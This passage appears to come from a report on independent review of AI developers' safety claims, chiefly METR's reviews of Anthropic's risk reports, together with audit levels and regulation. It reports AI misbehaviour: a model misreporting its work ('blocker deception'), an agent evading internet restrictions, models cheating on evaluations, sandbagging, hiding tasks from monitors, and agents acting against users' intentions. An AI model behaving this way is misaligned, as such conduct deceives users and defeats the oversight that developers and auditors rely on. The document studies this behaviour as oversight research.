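The decision was also fairly easy, because a model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risky one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users, thezvi reports. The announcement came days after OpenAI had paused training because an agent evaded its internet restrictions, so a risky release would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI's checks would face a harder test if customers loved a model and only the safety team had reason to fear it.

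Shelving a model also makes it hard to learn whether the tests were right. Unless OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra a closely monitored trial, nobody will know how often it would have deceived its users.

OpenAI hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "blocker deception". If a later model does better on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it may have become more honest or only learned to pass those tests. To tell which, OpenAI would need honesty tests that played no part in the model's training.

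## Outside review of developers' evidence

OpenAI both designed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and judged the results. Most developers work this way, so readers have to trust that the developer chose fair tests and made no mistakes. An outside reviewer can repeat the developer's tests, run new ones, or check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better software and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement within three months.

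| What a reviewer could do | In this example | Access needed | What the reviewer could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Survey the staff again | The questions and the employees | Staff opinion may be a poor guide to ability |
| Run a new test | Give the model research tasks | The model, computing power and time | Abilities that the new tasks don't bring out |
| Check the reasoning | Examine how the survey led to the conclusion | The full report, the raw answers and staff who can explain them | Faults in how the company ran the survey |

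METR checked the reasoning and pointed out that five of the 16 employees had first given a different answer, three saying that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. If Anthropic followed up with only those five, it could have corrected false alarms but not misses.

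Investigating an incident takes more access than reviewing a developer's evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training tasks had led it to misbehave.

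### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's sabotage reports in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). It reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in early 2026 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of its own internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it agreed with the claim.

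| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agreed |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security | Significant issues | Agreed |
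| Overall, the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agreed |

The second claim is worth little without the third, about which METR was uncertain.

Besides doubting the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, METR objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. It recommended stricter tests, and thought it was still possible to design tests that would set an upper limit on what current models could do. Barnett and Thiergart, by contrast, think no evaluation can set such a limit.

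METR also drew on its own tests to assess one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking Opus 4.6 was probably safe, which was its similarity to Opus 4.5. While measuring the two models' time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough, because METR used different software for the two models and did not look for cheating in the same way. From these tests and what Anthropic told it privately about the training, METR concluded that the models differed too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

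Anthropic's private answers to METR settled some objections and raised a new doubt. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them, but staff had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded its objection. Anthropic also disclosed faults in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on the test than Anthropic reported, so METR became slightly less worried about the model, but the faults made it slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes. METR could not have learned of these faults from the report, so a reviewer who only reads a report has to trust that the developer ran its experiments properly.

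METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a dramatic new ability. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. Anthropic could not have relied on this evidence when deciding to release the model, because the evidence came from use after the release. It is also weaker evidence against slow, hidden sabotage than against open misbehaviour.

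The review improved the report. After Anthropic revised it, METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. At 10 percent coverage, a model that misbehaves once has a 90 percent chance of going undetected, assuming the monitor catches all misbehavior in the activity it covers. A model that misbehaves ten times, independently, still has a 35 percent chance.

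### The later reviews

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about AI that automates research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. An updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reached the same judgement about the adequacy of Anthropic's evidence.

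METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, covers the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's summary, they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

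METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and drew on much deeper access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced, based on forecasts, that it had met its threshold for automated research.

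METR accepted that the risk was low in each of these reviews, so they don't show whether it would notice if a developer reached that conclusion wrongly. The reviews still provide some evidence of scrutiny, since METR disagreed about the warning threshold and rejected some of the arguments outright. But nobody has measured how often expert reviewers catch a badly flawed risk report. A developer could find out by planting known errors in a draft, much as AISI planted sandbagging models for its examiners.

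### What a reviewer may publish

METR's November review was part of a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR received staff surveys, scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. It estimated the speed-up since October 2025, measured by benchmark scores, at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

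*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR. METR could disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

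Anthropic has a safety reason as well as commercial ones for withholding technical details. ETV Bharat reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what had sped up the research would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That would increase the danger METR was investigating. This is a good argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator bound to secrecy. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

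Developers have kept different powers over different reviews.

| Work by METR | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report | Redact the review or veto its publication |
| October review | Redact the review or veto its publication |
| November review | Redact non-public information |
| *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies | Decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editorial control |

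Anthropic made little use of these powers in the first two cases. METR rephrased one minor point about Opus 4.6 to reveal less about the model's training. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic's comments but altered none of their conclusions.

A reviewer who knows about a veto may soften criticism in advance, even if the veto is never used. A veto also means that the published reviews might be only the favourable ones. Anthropic reduced this second problem in February by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

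*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful, after leading companies had just promised to let evaluators see their operations. An evaluator may have an office in the building and still test nothing. Readers need a stated claim, a test that could have shown the claim to be false, and enough of the result to judge it. In its November work, METR had access and probably evidence, but most of that evidence did not reach the public.

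Giving outside reviewers access to records can be useful even before they reach a conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search behind its July disclosure of three break-ins had missed. Anthropic might eventually have discovered the gap anyway, but it did so because its staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR after an outside request. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

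### Four levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can describe both a quick reading of a company's report and an 11-week investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader could conclude |
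|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best practice of early 2026, relying heavily on what the company provides | A particular system has the stated properties, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The company's wider practices support its claims, though some deception remains possible |
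| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine systems, processes and risks more fully | The claims hold up with little taken on trust, but serious deception is not ruled out |
| AAL-4 | Check enough to rule out significant deception | The company did not mislead the auditors about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. For now, then, no audit can rule out deception by a determined company. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. But they could have made their services look better by leaving out the two levels that nobody can reach yet.

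METR's reviews did not come with these labels. The October review seems to fall short of AAL-2 because it depended entirely on Anthropic's own report. The November investigation comes closer because it used internal data and interviews, but it covered one subject rather than the company's risks as a whole.

At the higher levels, auditors look beyond the model, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company developing it is careless. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's monitors, for example, might not have noticed that they were switched off during the July evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover security, internal use of models and how a company makes decisions about safety. The full findings would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

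### Money and time

Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators will be able to observe training and talk to staff. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

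The objection is strong because Accenture could lose future work from a company it criticises, and a reader can't tell whether that risk influenced a favourable report. But few organisations have both the staff and the money for such work, and somebody has to pay for it. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds. That would remove the payment but not all of the dependence on the company, because a nonprofit would still need its permission to return.

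Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one for financial auditors in the United States, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

Reviewers are also often short of time. METR sent Anthropic its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report two weeks after receiving the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a window of only four weeks. The companies gave METR access to internal models and their written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately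 acted against their users' intentions, so reviewers can find a lot in a short time, but they might miss a problem that develops over months.

A careful review can also arrive late. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its verdict on automated research 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. If ability doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration, it would have nearly doubled in those 16 weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, so that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change.

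### Whether companies act on what reviewers find

A good review protects nobody if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026) examines how often developers publicly responded to such reviews. The researchers collected 449 reports, containing 1,120 separate findings, that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

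The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding.

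| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| Significant risk, with a documented company response | 25 of 179 (14 percent) |
| Significant risk, without one | 154 of 179 (86 percent) |
| Any documented uptake in government policy | 40 of 211 (19 percent) |
| Binding government action | 1 of 211 |

The 86 percent figure may overstate the share of dangers that companies ignored. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, perhaps to avoid showing attackers where to look, or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 57 percent of the findings. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, which is itself a problem.

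The definition also leaves out some useful responses. Anthropic's revision of its Opus 4.6 report does not seem to count, since the company improved its argument rather than the model or its safeguards. Leaving out such revisions is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether evaluations make AI systems safer.

The researchers compared AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for developers to respond to findings and fix problems, and for someone to verify the fixes. A simple version would give a company a deadline to fix the problem or explain why it disagrees. The evaluator could then repeat the test and add one that the company had not seen.

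### Duties and pledges at the end of 2026

Most outside review of AI companies in the United States is still voluntary. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's scaling policy as committing the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full, public outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review, but had not requested one for the August report when thezvi wrote about it. The report includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude. This review may catch mistakes, but it is not independent.

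Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for the evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future work with the company to be on different terms from their October review. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors followed in November.

On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord would face embarrassment. That prospect may be enough to persuade a company to hire an auditor, but perhaps not to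 hand over damaging records.

State law is starting to go further. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as a company's security practices and chain of command. It is too infrequent for the models themselves, whose abilities would grow eightfold between audits if they doubled every four months. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend combining periodic audits with a new review after each major release or serious incident, and with continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.
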